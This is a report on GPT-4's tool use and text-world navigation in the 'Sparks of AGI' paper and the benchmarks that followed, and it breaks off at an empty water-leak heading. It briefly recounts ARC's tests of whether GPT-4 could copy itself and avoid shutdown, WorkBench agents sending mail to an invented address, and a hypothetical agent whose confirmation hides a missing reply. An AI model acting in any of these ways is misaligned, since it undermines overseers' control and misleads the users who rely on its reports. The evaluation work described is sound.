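# GPT-4's tool use and interaction with the world in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

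## What the Microsoft researchers tested and what they claimed

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* is a report of about 155 pages on an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Fourteen Microsoft researchers, with Sébastien Bubeck as lead author, published it in March 2023, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-4. They argued that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but the term usually means a system able to reason, plan and learn across many kinds of task at about human level. Much of the report covers writing, code and mathematics. Section 5 covers what happened when GPT-4's output had effects outside the conversation and the model received the results as text.

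According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a document, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. GPT-4 writes by predicting a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating. This process can't send an email by itself, so GPT-4 "uses a tool" by writing a line of text that another program treats as a command. That program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and GPT-4 continues from there. The set of commands a program accepts in this way is its API (application programming interface).

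The Microsoft team first saw GPT-4 about six months before its public release. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme that interviews several of the paper's authors, dates the first demonstration at Microsoft's headquarters to September 2022. A limited number of employees then got access after signing non-disclosure agreements. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reports that the researchers were working on integrating GPT-4 with the Bing search engine and had an unrestricted version, which OpenAI had not yet tuned for release.

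The researchers took intelligence to include the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. Section 5 of the paper used games and tools to test planning and problem-solving and, to a lesser extent, learning from experience. This report covers three of its demonstrations. In one, GPT-4 used calendar and email commands to arrange a dinner on an evening when everyone was free. In another, it explored a text-only house by issuing commands and receiving descriptions in return. In the third, it guided a human partner through fixing a water leak. The descriptions of all three, here and in later sections, are based on the researchers' interviews and on independent accounts, not on the text of the paper.

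### Goals from a prompt and goals of one's own

In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the month the paper was published, Bubeck described a generally intelligent system as one that can understand and reason about any topic that comes up, bring up information, use tools, and interact with humans and with an environment. Tool use is part of this definition, so on his account arranging a dinner counts as evidence of general intelligence.

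Bubeck gave simple examples. If a user tells GPT-4 that it has access to a search engine, it will write a search request when it lacks some piece of information. If a user invents an API and explains its commands in ordinary English, GPT-4 will apply them to a problem. Bubeck called this ability emergent, meaning that it appears as developers enlarge a model and its training data. That may be right, but Bubeck also said in the same conversation that the team did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used, so they could not rule out that the data contained many examples of programs calling other programs.

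Bubeck also acknowledged GPT-4's limitations, and called it "lowercase" AGI because of them. It had no memory between sessions, so a user who explained a new API in one session had to explain it again in the next. It also couldn't plan far ahead. Bubeck gave the example of asking it to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, to reach a different specified total. A person tries out candidates, such as turning the 21 into 22, which adds 27, or the 3 into 4, which adds 7, until one fits. Bubeck reported that GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random. Its wrong answer then became part of the text from which it was predicting, and it went on to justify the mistake.

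The researchers showed GPT-4 organising a dinner and also said that it could not plan, but the two observations are compatible. In the arithmetic puzzle, GPT-4 has to do all its trial and error before it begins the answer. In the dinner task, much of that is unnecessary because GPT-4 can request information from the calendar and the guests and base its next step on the reply. A task that supplies new information after every move requires little foresight, at least when early mistakes do little harm. Success in Section 5 is therefore fairly weak evidence of the kind of planning that the researchers found missing.

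The last gap was intrinsic motivation, meaning aims of one's own. Bubeck said that current systems had none: "All they want to do is to generate the next token." He considered whether general intelligence requires such motivation to be more a philosophical question than a technical one, but speculated that a system able to run its own experiments in a simulator might acquire some motivation to improve itself. The host, Ashley Llorens, then introduced the terms "agent" and "goal-oriented behavior". Llorens suggested that systems showing such behaviour would need serious sandboxing (confinement to a closed environment), and Bubeck agreed.

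That exchange moves quickly between goal-directed behaviour and intrinsic motivation, and the difference matters throughout Section 5. Goal-directed behaviour is choosing steps towards a goal and adjusting them in response to feedback, whoever set the goal. Intrinsic motivation is having goals beyond those that someone else has set. A taxi driver who finds a way round a closed road is behaving in a goal-directed way, even if the driver has no interest in the destination. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document for the model's launch, uses "agentic" in something close to the goal-directed sense. It applies the word to systems that can accomplish goals which nobody has spelled out in detail and which did not appear in training, that focus on specific objectives, and that plan over the long term. OpenAI added that the word did not imply sentience.

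The three demonstrations could test only goal-directed behaviour. In each, a human gave GPT-4 the goal, which was to arrange a dinner, explore a house or stop a leak. The interesting question is how well GPT-4's next step fitted what it had just received. The set-up could not have revealed an aim of GPT-4's own, and if it had dropped the dinner to do something else, that would have looked like a malfunction. The researchers do not seem to have thought otherwise. They listed equipping language models with agency and intrinsic motivation as a direction for future work, and warned that it would require great care over alignment and safety.

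Early GPT-4 had a limited ability to pursue goals. OpenAI gave several pre-release versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, which connected the model to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether it could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at these tasks. The tests were preliminary and far more demanding than booking a table, but they suggest that success at a simple errand doesn't show the model could sustain a long, open-ended project.

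### Why the team used demonstrations instead of benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck gave Microsoft Research several reasons for doing something else.

One problem was contamination. A model that has seen the questions in training may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. Google's BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, contains a hidden code that lets researchers detect this, and Bubeck said GPT-4 could reproduce the code. OpenAI confirmed that portions of BIG-bench had been included in the training data by mistake, and it left the suite out of its published results.

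Another difficulty is that exams written for people leave out abilities that people can be assumed to have. GPT-4 did extremely well on mock interviews for software engineers, but such interviews don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, which was one of the main things an employer would have to know about GPT-4.

Finally, Bubeck argued that interaction is hard to score. For example, a benchmark might ask for a positive film review and use a human-written review as the reference answer. If GPT-4 writes something quite different, it is unclear whether its review is worse or better. Bubeck thought that any test of how a system deals with people and tools had the same problem.

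This argument works well for film reviews but less well for Section 5. A dinner invitation can take many forms, but it is easy to check whether an evening is free in everyone's calendar, or whether a route through a house reaches the kitchen. The team could have generated a hundred calendars, run GPT-4 on each, and counted the successes. Other researchers later did something similar for navigation, using a test protocol called CogEval. Interaction was hard to benchmark in early 2023 partly because few benchmarks for it existed yet.

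The team invented tasks that were unlikely to exist online. This American Life describes the best-known ones. Bubeck asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. He also asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, an obscure language for producing diagrams, and got a crude but recognisable animal. Ece Kamar, another author, suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere, so the researchers deleted the horn from the code and turned the animal to face the other way. They then gave the code to a fresh session and asked it to add a horn, which it placed on the head.

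That last step makes the unicorn a respectable experiment, because the team changed the task in a way that would have exposed memorization. Interactive tasks also offer some protection against memorization, since the training data can't contain a reply that a person hasn't typed yet. But this protection covers only the particular exchange. The internet is full of emails about dinner and advice about plumbing, so these tasks test GPT-4 on new examples of a very familiar kind of conversation, which is much easier than handling a new kind.

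### Secrecy, publicity and the authors' replies

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who is critical of current AI, responded within a day of the announcement and called the report a press release "masquerading as science". His main complaint was that Microsoft and OpenAI had published two very long papers about a model without disclosing its architecture or training set, so other scientists could not test the claim of general intelligence. He also raised a worry from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to put users' experiments into its training data. If so, a new task that a researcher invented to test one version of the model could be in the training data for the next.

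Marcus said the companies had revealed "nothing," which is a slight exaggeration. OpenAI did say that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, and that it was trained on both publicly available and licensed data. But it withheld the model's size, its hardware, and how the company had assembled the data, citing competition and safety. Those omissions are enough to support Marcus's argument. He and Bubeck both started from the premise that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data. Bubeck concluded that testers must think up new tasks, while Marcus concluded that they could never be sure a task was new.

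The complaint predates GPT-4. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the researcher Julian Michael recalls that after GPT-3's release in 2020, people dismissed experiments on a commercial product, which others could not reproduce, as "API science". Defenders replied that the most capable systems were commercial products and somebody had to study them. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist who gave up on a planned benchmark at the time, described the work as "product testing for free".

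Another objection concerned motive. *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* (Metz, 2023), a New York Times article reprinted by the Khaleej Times, quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who saw the report as an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was milder in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), finding interesting phenomena in the report along with "some really over-the-top claims". Microsoft's financial interest is a reason to ask how many other transcripts the researchers had to choose from, though it does not make the published ones false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and also an interested party, said that same month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI",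 as BigDATAwire reports.

The most practical objection was that outsiders could not repeat the experiments. According to the Khaleej Times, the team had used an early version, from before the fine-tuning against hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft described the public version as less powerful. OpenAI, however, wrote that the launch version was better in some respects than the early versions it had given to ARC, with a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account) and improved problem-solving. Both statements may be true, since the two groups may have had different versions and the companies were discussing different abilities. If the public GPT-4 managed to arrange the dinner, that would support the researchers' claims, but if it failed, they could say that they had used a stronger model.

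Microsoft's researchers were not the only ones to see GPT-4 combine tools to reach a goal. In a safety test for OpenAI, an expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a catalogue check and a planner for chemical synthesis, and by chaining these tools found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. However, OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the document describing this test.

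As Sap pointed out, the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal and acknowledges that it may not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Their answer was candid but did little to address Sap's complaint.

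In March 2025 Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, debated the linguist Emily Bender at an event summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bubeck still argued that benchmarks do not show understanding, and that one can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes. Bender answered that saying a system understands is an extraordinary claim, and that the data needed to verify the claim must not be hidden.

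Secrecy about the training data seriously weakens any claim in Section 5 about how GPT-4 arrived at its steps, but it casts much less doubt on the observation that GPT-4 produced them. Other objections concern single demonstrations, such as whether the dinner prompt all but dictated the use of tools, or whether advice about a leak can be evidence of intelligence if intelligence needs a body. The demonstrations also show only that GPT-4 can do these tasks, not how often it fails, which anyone thinking of letting it manage their calendar would want to know. Kamar, one of the paper's fourteen authors, told Metz that GPT-4's behaviours "are not always consistent".

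## Arranging a dinner by calendar and email

The researchers also ran tool tests simpler than the dinner task. These used commands such as SEARCH("query") to search the web, CALC(expression) to do a calculation, and CHARACTER(string, index) to pick out one character of a text.

Suppose a user wants the value of 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" uses this sum elsewhere to show that GPT-4 is weak at arithmetic but does better when asked to write out each step. With a tool, the prompt lists the commands, explains each one briefly, and ends with the question. GPT-4 writes CALC(116\*114 + 178\*157). A separate program pauses GPT-4's output, does the calculation and adds the result, 41170, to the text. GPT-4 then continues and will probably give 41,170 as the answer. If the question needs more, GPT-4 can write another command, and the loop repeats until it writes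 an ordinary answer.

GPT-4 has to write each command in exactly the form the program expects. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a test of office tasks, required it to put the word ACTION before each command. GPT-4's most frequent error was failing to follow the format, and when it left the word out, the command did not run.

### The dinner

The researchers asked GPT-4 to arrange a dinner with three people on a night when everyone was free. According to BigDATAwire, GPT-4 used the commands available to it to check the user's calendar, email the other people, book the dinner and send the user the details.

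This task is harder than the sum because each step depends on the result of an earlier one. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. GPT-4 has to read the calendar before it can sensibly propose those nights, and it needs the guests' replies before it can book one. If the replies rule out Tuesday and Friday, it has to book Thursday. A model that had only learned what dinner emails look like could write a well-written confirmation for Friday. A correct booking is therefore some evidence that GPT-4 used the information it received, which goal-directed behaviour requires.

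Independent accounts leave it unclear whether GPT-4 had access to a working calendar and mailbox or whether the researchers typed in the results and the guests' replies themselves. GPT-4 received text in either case, so a reader can still judge whether its next step fit that text.

Whether the services and guests are real matters a lot in judging whether GPT-4 could manage a real calendar. Real services fail or return incomplete lists, and real guests write "probably, if I can get a babysitter" and then don't reply for two days. A researcher who plays the guests and wants the dinner to happen is likely to write clearer replies.

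### How much the prompt gave away

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" claims that GPT-4 could use tools with "very minimal instruction and no demonstrations", meaning no worked examples in the prompt showing a command and its result. Bubeck makes a stronger claim, that GPT-4 could also use an API the user had just invented. This is stronger because GPT-4 can't have memorised the manual for a tool that didn't exist when it was trained.

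One objection is that the prompt was leading. Documents that introduce a command usually go on to use it. If a prompt includes a SEARCH command followed by a question, a system that predicts likely text will probably write SEARCH, whether or not it has recognized that it needs to. A better test would leave GPT-4 to discover that it needed help.

Bubeck's own example gives this objection some support. Speaking to Microsoft Research, he described telling the model, "You can use Bing if there is some information that you're missing". The instruction covers both which tool GPT-4 has and when to use it. The model still has to recognise that it is missing something, but it doesn't have to think of looking it up. Sharick's (2023) Temple University slides, *Paper Review*, list the same limitation, that GPT-4 needed a prompt saying it was allowed or expected to use tools.

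Sharick notes that GPT-4 could not always tell when to search and when to answer from what it already knew, and might look up something as familiar as a capital city. Such unnecessary searches are to be expected if GPT-4 uses tools mainly because of the prompt, so that objection seems right about when it uses them.

The list of calendar and email commands explains less about the dinner. It makes GPT-4 likely to use those commands, but it doesn't determine their order, which nights to propose, or which night to book after the replies come in. There is nothing improper about listing the tools, since a new employee also has to find out which calendar the office uses.

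The most informative result on whether GPT-4 understood its tools is a failure. The researchers gave it an easy task with a deliberately odd API, which included "reverse" versions of functions for getting a character from a text and joining two texts. GPT-4 called both as if they were the ordinary versions. A reverse join of "sun" and "flower", for instance, would presumably give "flowersun", but GPT-4 wrote its commands as though such a function would give "sunflower". In one example it noticed that the output was reversed, but treated this as an error.

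This makes GPT-4's success with the invented API less impressive. Made-up commands usually have names that match what they do, so a model can often use them correctly by treating them like similar commands it saw in training. When the stated use of a function was the reverse of the familiar one, GPT-4 followed the familiar one. Another possible explanation is that language models of the time often had trouble with negation and reversal in general. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by giving the same function a meaningless name, such as "blip". If GPT-4 then used it correctly, the familiar name was the problem.

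As for goals, GPT-4 chose only the intermediate ones, such as learning when the guests were free. The dinner itself was the user's idea.

### Testing office agents on hundreds of tasks

Within about a year, other researchers had built tests that measured how often models succeed at errands like the dinner.

In *NATURAL PLAN*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tested only the step of finding a free time. They wrote 1,000 scheduling problems and put everyone's calendar in the prompt, so the model needed no tools. In one problem, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00, as early as possible. Gerald's first meeting starts at 10:30. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30 and again from 10:00, so the answer is 9:30. Other problems involved up to seven people, or two people over up to five days. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and accepted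 only the exact answer.

A year after the Sparks paper, GPT-4 Turbo, a later and stronger version of GPT-4, found the right slot 41.2% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, found it 48.9% of the time. These results don't contradict the dinner demonstration, since a few free evenings are much easier to compare than several crowded working days. But they suggest that the dinner would have been a poor guide to how well GPT-4 could schedule busier guests.

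Newer models no longer have that difficulty. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes the Natural Plan tests as saturated by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which means the tests are now too easy to reveal much about such models. Even the small GPT-5-mini solved 88% of the calendar problems, but only 24% when it also had to allow for travel between meetings.

WorkBench is closer to the whole dinner task. Styles and colleagues built a mock office with 300 calendar events, 500 emails and three other databases, and gave the model 26 commands for reading and changing them. They set 690 tasks, such as emailing Sarah to arrange a catch-up if the user hadn't met her in the past week. They scored each task by comparing the final state of the databases with the correct one, so an agent could use any sequence of steps and recover from mistakes.

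GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks. It did best on calendar tasks, completing 65%, and completed 48% of email tasks. It completed 40% of the tasks that combined several areas, as the dinner did, and in 29% of those tasks it made a change it shouldn't have made.

The errors also bear on the leading-prompt objection. In one task, the user wanted some emails forwarded to a colleague called Fatima. GPT-4 had a command for finding addresses, but it made one up and sent the emails to fatima@example.com. It seems to have copied the pattern from a sample address in the tool instructions, so the prompt led it away from the command it needed. Supplying extra commands also did some harm. Accuracy was 43% with all 26 commands and 49% with only those relevant to each task.

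Two of the same researchers repeated the exercise in June 2026 in *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026). The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9%.

The improvement is large, but the jump from 43% to 97.7% overstates it. The researchers had corrected unfair questions and wrong answers in the original test, and those corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% under the same scoring. They had also replaced the fragile ACTION format with the structured tool calls that model providers now offer. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 61.3% under the 2026 conditions. Newer models may also have seen WorkBench's tasks and answers in training, since both have been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller acknowledge that they can't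 separate memorisation from real improvement.

The best models reportedly no longer book the wrong slot or change the wrong event. Their remaining errors are mostly due to faulty reasoning. In one task, the user wanted a meeting with Dmitri only if he had overdue tasks. Dmitri had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the model booked the meeting anyway.

### Guests, distractions and bad news

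In WorkBench, the agent gets one request and then works alone, whereas the dinner depended on the guests' replies. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of exchange by having a language model play a customer, while the agent has a set of commands and a company's rules to follow. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 Turbo, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Its score on the retail tasks fell below 25% when it had to get the same task right in all eight of eight attempts. Someone who arranges a dinner every week would care about this reliability, which cannot be measured from a single transcript.

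*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the leading prompt more directly. It has 1,000 tasks for 36 real services, including Slack and GitHub, and the requests never name a tool. For each task the agent has 6 to 37 tools available. It needs 2 to 8 of them, and the rest are plausible distractions. Because the services are live, they also return errors and impose usage limits, which a researcher typing in replies would probably leave out.

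Meta's Muse Spark did best, passing 82.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 Pro passed 44.5%, and in 40.1% of its failures it called no tool, even though tools were available and the tasks required them. Giving a model tools evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use them, so the leading-prompt objection can't fully account for tool use, at least in later models. Bandi and colleagues attributed most failures (63.3%) to problems other than calling tools, such as misunderstanding the request, stopping too early, or drawing the wrong conclusion from good results. For example, an agent might book the restaurant after hearing from only two of the three guests.

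MCP-Atlas still gives the agent a list of tools. *COCOABENCH* (2026) is closer to the test the objection calls for, because each of its 153 tasks consists of an instruction and a way to check the final answer, with no fixed set of tools. Most tasks require some mix of web search, coding and interpreting images. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the company's coding agent Codex, solved 45.1%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a different benchmark that tests operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

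As agents fail less often, it matters more whether they report their failures. An agent arranging the dinner might get no reply from one guest, book the table anyway, and send the user a confirmation that doesn't mention the missing reply. A test that checks only the final calendar could mark the booking as wrong, but it would miss the misleading confirmation.

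## Exploring a house described in text

In the dinner task, GPT-4 could tell from the request that it needed to find out when everyone was free. Exploring the house was more open-ended. In this text-based game, GPT-4 moved between rooms with commands such as "go north", read a description of each room, and then drew a map of the house. Its only information about the layout came from its own commands and the game's replies.

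### What one correct map shows

Suppose a player starts in a hall, goes north to a kitchen, east to a dining room and south to a study. If the rooms are all the same size, the study must be directly east of the hall, because the moves north and south cancel out. That fact isn't in the transcript, so a player who draws the study in the right place has worked it out by combining the three moves. A correct map is therefore some evidence that GPT-4 was keeping track of where the rooms were.

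How much evidence GPT-4's map provides depends on the house. If every room opens off a single corridor, GPT-4 can get the map right by copying, turning transcript entries such as "hall, go north, kitchen" into lines between rooms. Houses also tend to resemble one another, so a model that has read thousands of descriptions could guess that the dining room is next to the kitchen and usually be right. A test on one small house can't show whether GPT-4 copied, guessed or worked out the layout. Drawing a map also doesn't show that GPT-4 could use it to plan a route it hadn't already taken.

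Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, because a rat that runs through a maze without mistakes may only have learned a series of turns. Edward Tolman let rats explore a maze with no reward. When he later added food, they quickly found the shortest way to it. Tolman concluded that they had formed a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places connect that lets an animal plan new routes. Researchers can test for a cognitive map by asking for a route the subject has never taken, or by changing the maze and seeing whether the subject's choices change too.

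### CogEval

Six months after the Sparks paper, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) gave tests of this kind to GPT-4 and seven other models in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. All eight researchers worked at Microsoft, and one of them, Hamid Palangi, had also co-written the Sparks paper. They complained that most claims about language models' cognitive abilities rested on anecdotes.

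CogEval replaces anecdotes with repeated measurements. The researchers took six layouts from earlier experiments on people. Some were simple lines or trees of rooms, and others were clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. The researchers described each layout as numbered rooms, as people who knew one another, or as connected objects, and gave the models several tasks on each. The original experiments had used videos or images, so the written versions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The team ran each prompt 30 times on the OpenAI models at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), and ran the other models once per setting.

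The simplest layout has a lobby and six rooms. From the lobby, the player can enter room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. A player who wants the most money should choose room 2.

The prompt then changes where two doors lead. The player lands in room 3 and finds that its door now leads to room 6, then lands in room 4 and finds that its door now leads to room 5. The chests and the lobby doors stay the same. Back in the lobby, the right choice is now room 1, which leads through room 3 to the 50 dollars. Room 2, the best choice last time, now leads only to the 10 dollars. The player has never walked either new route from start to finish, so GPT-4 has to combine the first half of an old route with what it has just learned about a door.

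These are the average shares of correct answers, across the different layouts and kinds of item:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Route of one step | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Route of two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Route of three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Connections change | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rewards change | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| A new shortcut appears | 0.56 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the goal was in an adjacent room, and got worse with each extra step needed to reach it. It was little better than its predecessor at adapting to changed connections between rooms. In the six-room version, random guessing would be right half the time, so an average of 0.60 is not impressive.

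Layouts with clusters of rooms were much harder. When the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 runs at temperature 0, and at higher temperatures it succeeded at most 10% of the time. The models' routes included connections that didn't exist, were needlessly long, or looped. Size alone doesn't explain this, since models often did worse with 15 rooms than with 16 rooms that had better links between clusters.

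But the models did well when the researchers asked them to list which rooms were connected. Such a list contains most of the information in a drawn map. A model could therefore describe a layout correctly and still be unable to find its way through it, so the drawing in the Sparks paper is much weaker evidence of planning than it looks.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had little or no capacity for cognitive maps. That conclusion may be too strong. A model could represent a layout well but search it badly, and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" had already reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning ahead. When the prompt added an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's score on the shortcut task rose from 0.56 to 1.00, so in that case it evidently had the information it needed. The same kind of instruction didn't help when the shortcut was a teleportation portal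 (0.54 without it, 0.50 with it). The team also gave GPT-4 an explanation of breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away, then every room two steps away, and so on. This improved its routes within a cluster but hardly helped it reach the next one.

CogEval's prompts described the layout, and GPT-4 had to produce a whole route or choice at once. In the house, it chose one move at a time and read the result, so it could recover from a wrong turn by going back. GPT-4's failures on CogEval therefore don't mean that it would have got lost in the house, but they make its success there weak evidence that it could have planned a route beforehand.

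### Separate links or a single map

The gap between listing connections and using them may have to do with how language models store relations. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied this in 11 open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect and alter. The models were given pairs of facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relationship that followed from them, in this case that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

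The researchers wanted to know when the models computed this. They ran a second prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then copied the internal activity for the second fact, about Beth and Carol, from this prompt into the first. That fact has the same wording in both prompts, but if a model computes Carol's place in the whole family as it reads, the copied activity should contain the information that Carol is Alice's sister, and the model's answer should change.

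Usually the answer didn't change. The models mostly seemed to store the two links separately and join them only when a question required it. The exceptions were clearest in the family trees, where some answers shifted towards the second prompt.

These experiments didn't include GPT-4 or any navigation. But if models store rooms in the same way, a model exploring a house collects a list of doors, and each further step in a planned route requires another join, which could go wrong. That would fit GPT-4's decline from 0.99 on one-step routes to 0.55 on three-step routes.

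### Finding the way back in Zork

Other researchers tested mapping in games written for people. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (April 2023), Tsai, Zhou and colleagues used *Zork I*, a famous text game in which the player searches an underground empire for treasure. They gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough, including the game's replies, and then asked it for directions. To get from the Cellar to the Gallery, for example, a player goes south and then east, but ChatGPT answered north and then east.

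It answered 39.4% of these navigation questions correctly. On two-step routes that the walkthrough hadn't covered, it got 3.8%, compared with about 1% for random guessing. These routes were covered ones in reverse, so a player with even a rough map should have managed many of them.

They also stopped after each of the 70 steps and asked ChatGPT what it should try to achieve next. It gave a sensible goal 17 times. More often it named the next action, such as examining a sword, without any larger purpose. Just after climbing down a cliff, it proposed climbing back up without first looking around. Exploration depends on goals like these because the player has to work out which doors are worth trying.

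Tsai and colleagues report these results for ChatGPT and none for GPT-4, so their paper can't refute a claim about GPT-4. The two models differ a lot on this kind of question. On *MANGO* (2024), a benchmark made from walkthroughs of 53 text games, GPT-3.5 found 15% of the routes whose steps all appeared in the walkthrough and 3% of those with at least one step that didn't. GPT-4 found 55% and 45%.

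GPT-4's score fell by only ten points on routes the transcript didn't cover, while GPT-3.5's collapsed, which suggests that GPT-4 wasn't just restating the transcript. This test supports the Sparks interpretation of the house example better than the example itself does, because it covers many layouts and asks for routes that nobody had walked. Doing well on it still doesn't require a full cognitive map, because most of the steps missing from the transcript were reversals, which a model can get right by applying the rule that south undoes north.

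GPT-4 also got about half of the route questions wrong. People who tried a sample of 31 got 82% right, but they spent about half an hour on each and made notes or drew maps.

Another experiment in *MANGO* tested whether GPT-4 had worked out the map from what it read. At 284 moments in the games when the best action was to move to another location, GPT-4 chose the right move 55% of the time. When the prompt also listed how to reach nearby locations, its accuracy rose to 75%. A player with a complete map of the places already visited would have gained little from that list.

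### Longer games and newer models

The house was small, and success in small text worlds has turned out to be a poor predictor of success in large ones. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 122 text games. Ten of these, generated with TextWorld software, are cooking tasks in which the player has to find and prepare the ingredients for a recipe in a world of up to 12 locations. The best model scored 100% on these, but the best score on 54 games that people had written for other people to enjoy was 13.4%.

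The second figure is low partly because the researchers stopped every game after 100 steps to save money. Even a player following the walkthrough would have only 57% of the points by then, so the best model still earned only a little under a quarter of what was available. The same gap appears for GPT-4o, which scores 83.6% on the cooking games and 5.6% on the human-written ones, according to Microsoft's *tale suite*, the collection's leaderboard.

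Zork was in the second group. The models repeated actions that had already failed and cycled between the same few locations, and some kept trying to open a door after they had found another way in. They made little progress even though they may have seen transcripts of Zork in training. Cui and colleagues strongly suspected that they had, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mentioned the game in its written reasoning.

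However, these scores depend on more than mapping. A player can know where everything is in Zork and still not realise that they need a lamp in a dark room.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, tested models on 25 classic games from Infocom, the company that published Zork, with a limit of 500 steps. Models could return to any earlier point in a game, and the researchers measured progress by milestones instead of the games' own points. GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through on average, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets in its prompt. The booklets contain graded and often cryptic hints, not full solutions. The gain suggests that a large part of the difficulty lies in working out what the puzzles require.

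Navigation was a problem too. In the game *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up, which were still in the transcript. ChatGPT had failed at the same kind of reversal two years earlier. The newer models had much longer transcripts, sometimes over 100,000 tokens, so they may have had more trouble finding the relevant moves than reversing them.

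Models released since then have done better at Zork, but by less than one might expect. ChatGPT scored 10 points when Tsai and colleagues had it play without help in 2023. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of 350 points, and that the average across models was below 10% of the total. Neither a detailed manual nor extra reasoning time made a noticeable difference. ChatGPT 5.2 kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. In one run, Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through a maze and later reached a dark area without a light. Gerrits ran each model only five times per prompt and had no human players for comparison, so it is hard to judge how bad 75 points is. A run also ended whenever the character died, so a single mistake could greatly lower the score.

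Supplying the map makes Zork much easier. In Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, each player received the manual, a map and a guide to winning the game. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222, and a person scored the full 350. Each played only once, and the set-up differed from Gerrits's in other ways, but o3-pro outscored Claude Opus 4.5 despite being an older model, so the map and guide probably account for much of the difference. Following a known route through a large world seems much easier for these models than discovering one.

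Judging by the newest figures, the original demonstration seems sound but narrow. By 2025, models could handle small, regular text worlds well, and GPT-4's success in one house fits that pattern. Large games remained difficult for every model in these studies, including some far stronger than GPT-4. The top result on the human-written games in Microsoft's table is 16.1%, for OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but the table doesn't include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

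*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, describes a more recent result in a much smaller game, a 10-room dungeon that a developer wrote from scratch as a private test. The player has to find three keys and use them on the final door. The hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank in another room, and the crank's handle is in a third. Presumably the rotation changes which exits connect, so the player has to revise the map during the game, much as in CogEval's swapped-door task. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to finish the game since the developer began testing in April. It used an agent harness, software that manages the model's interaction with the game, which may have contributed to the result.

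## Guiding a person through fixing a water leak

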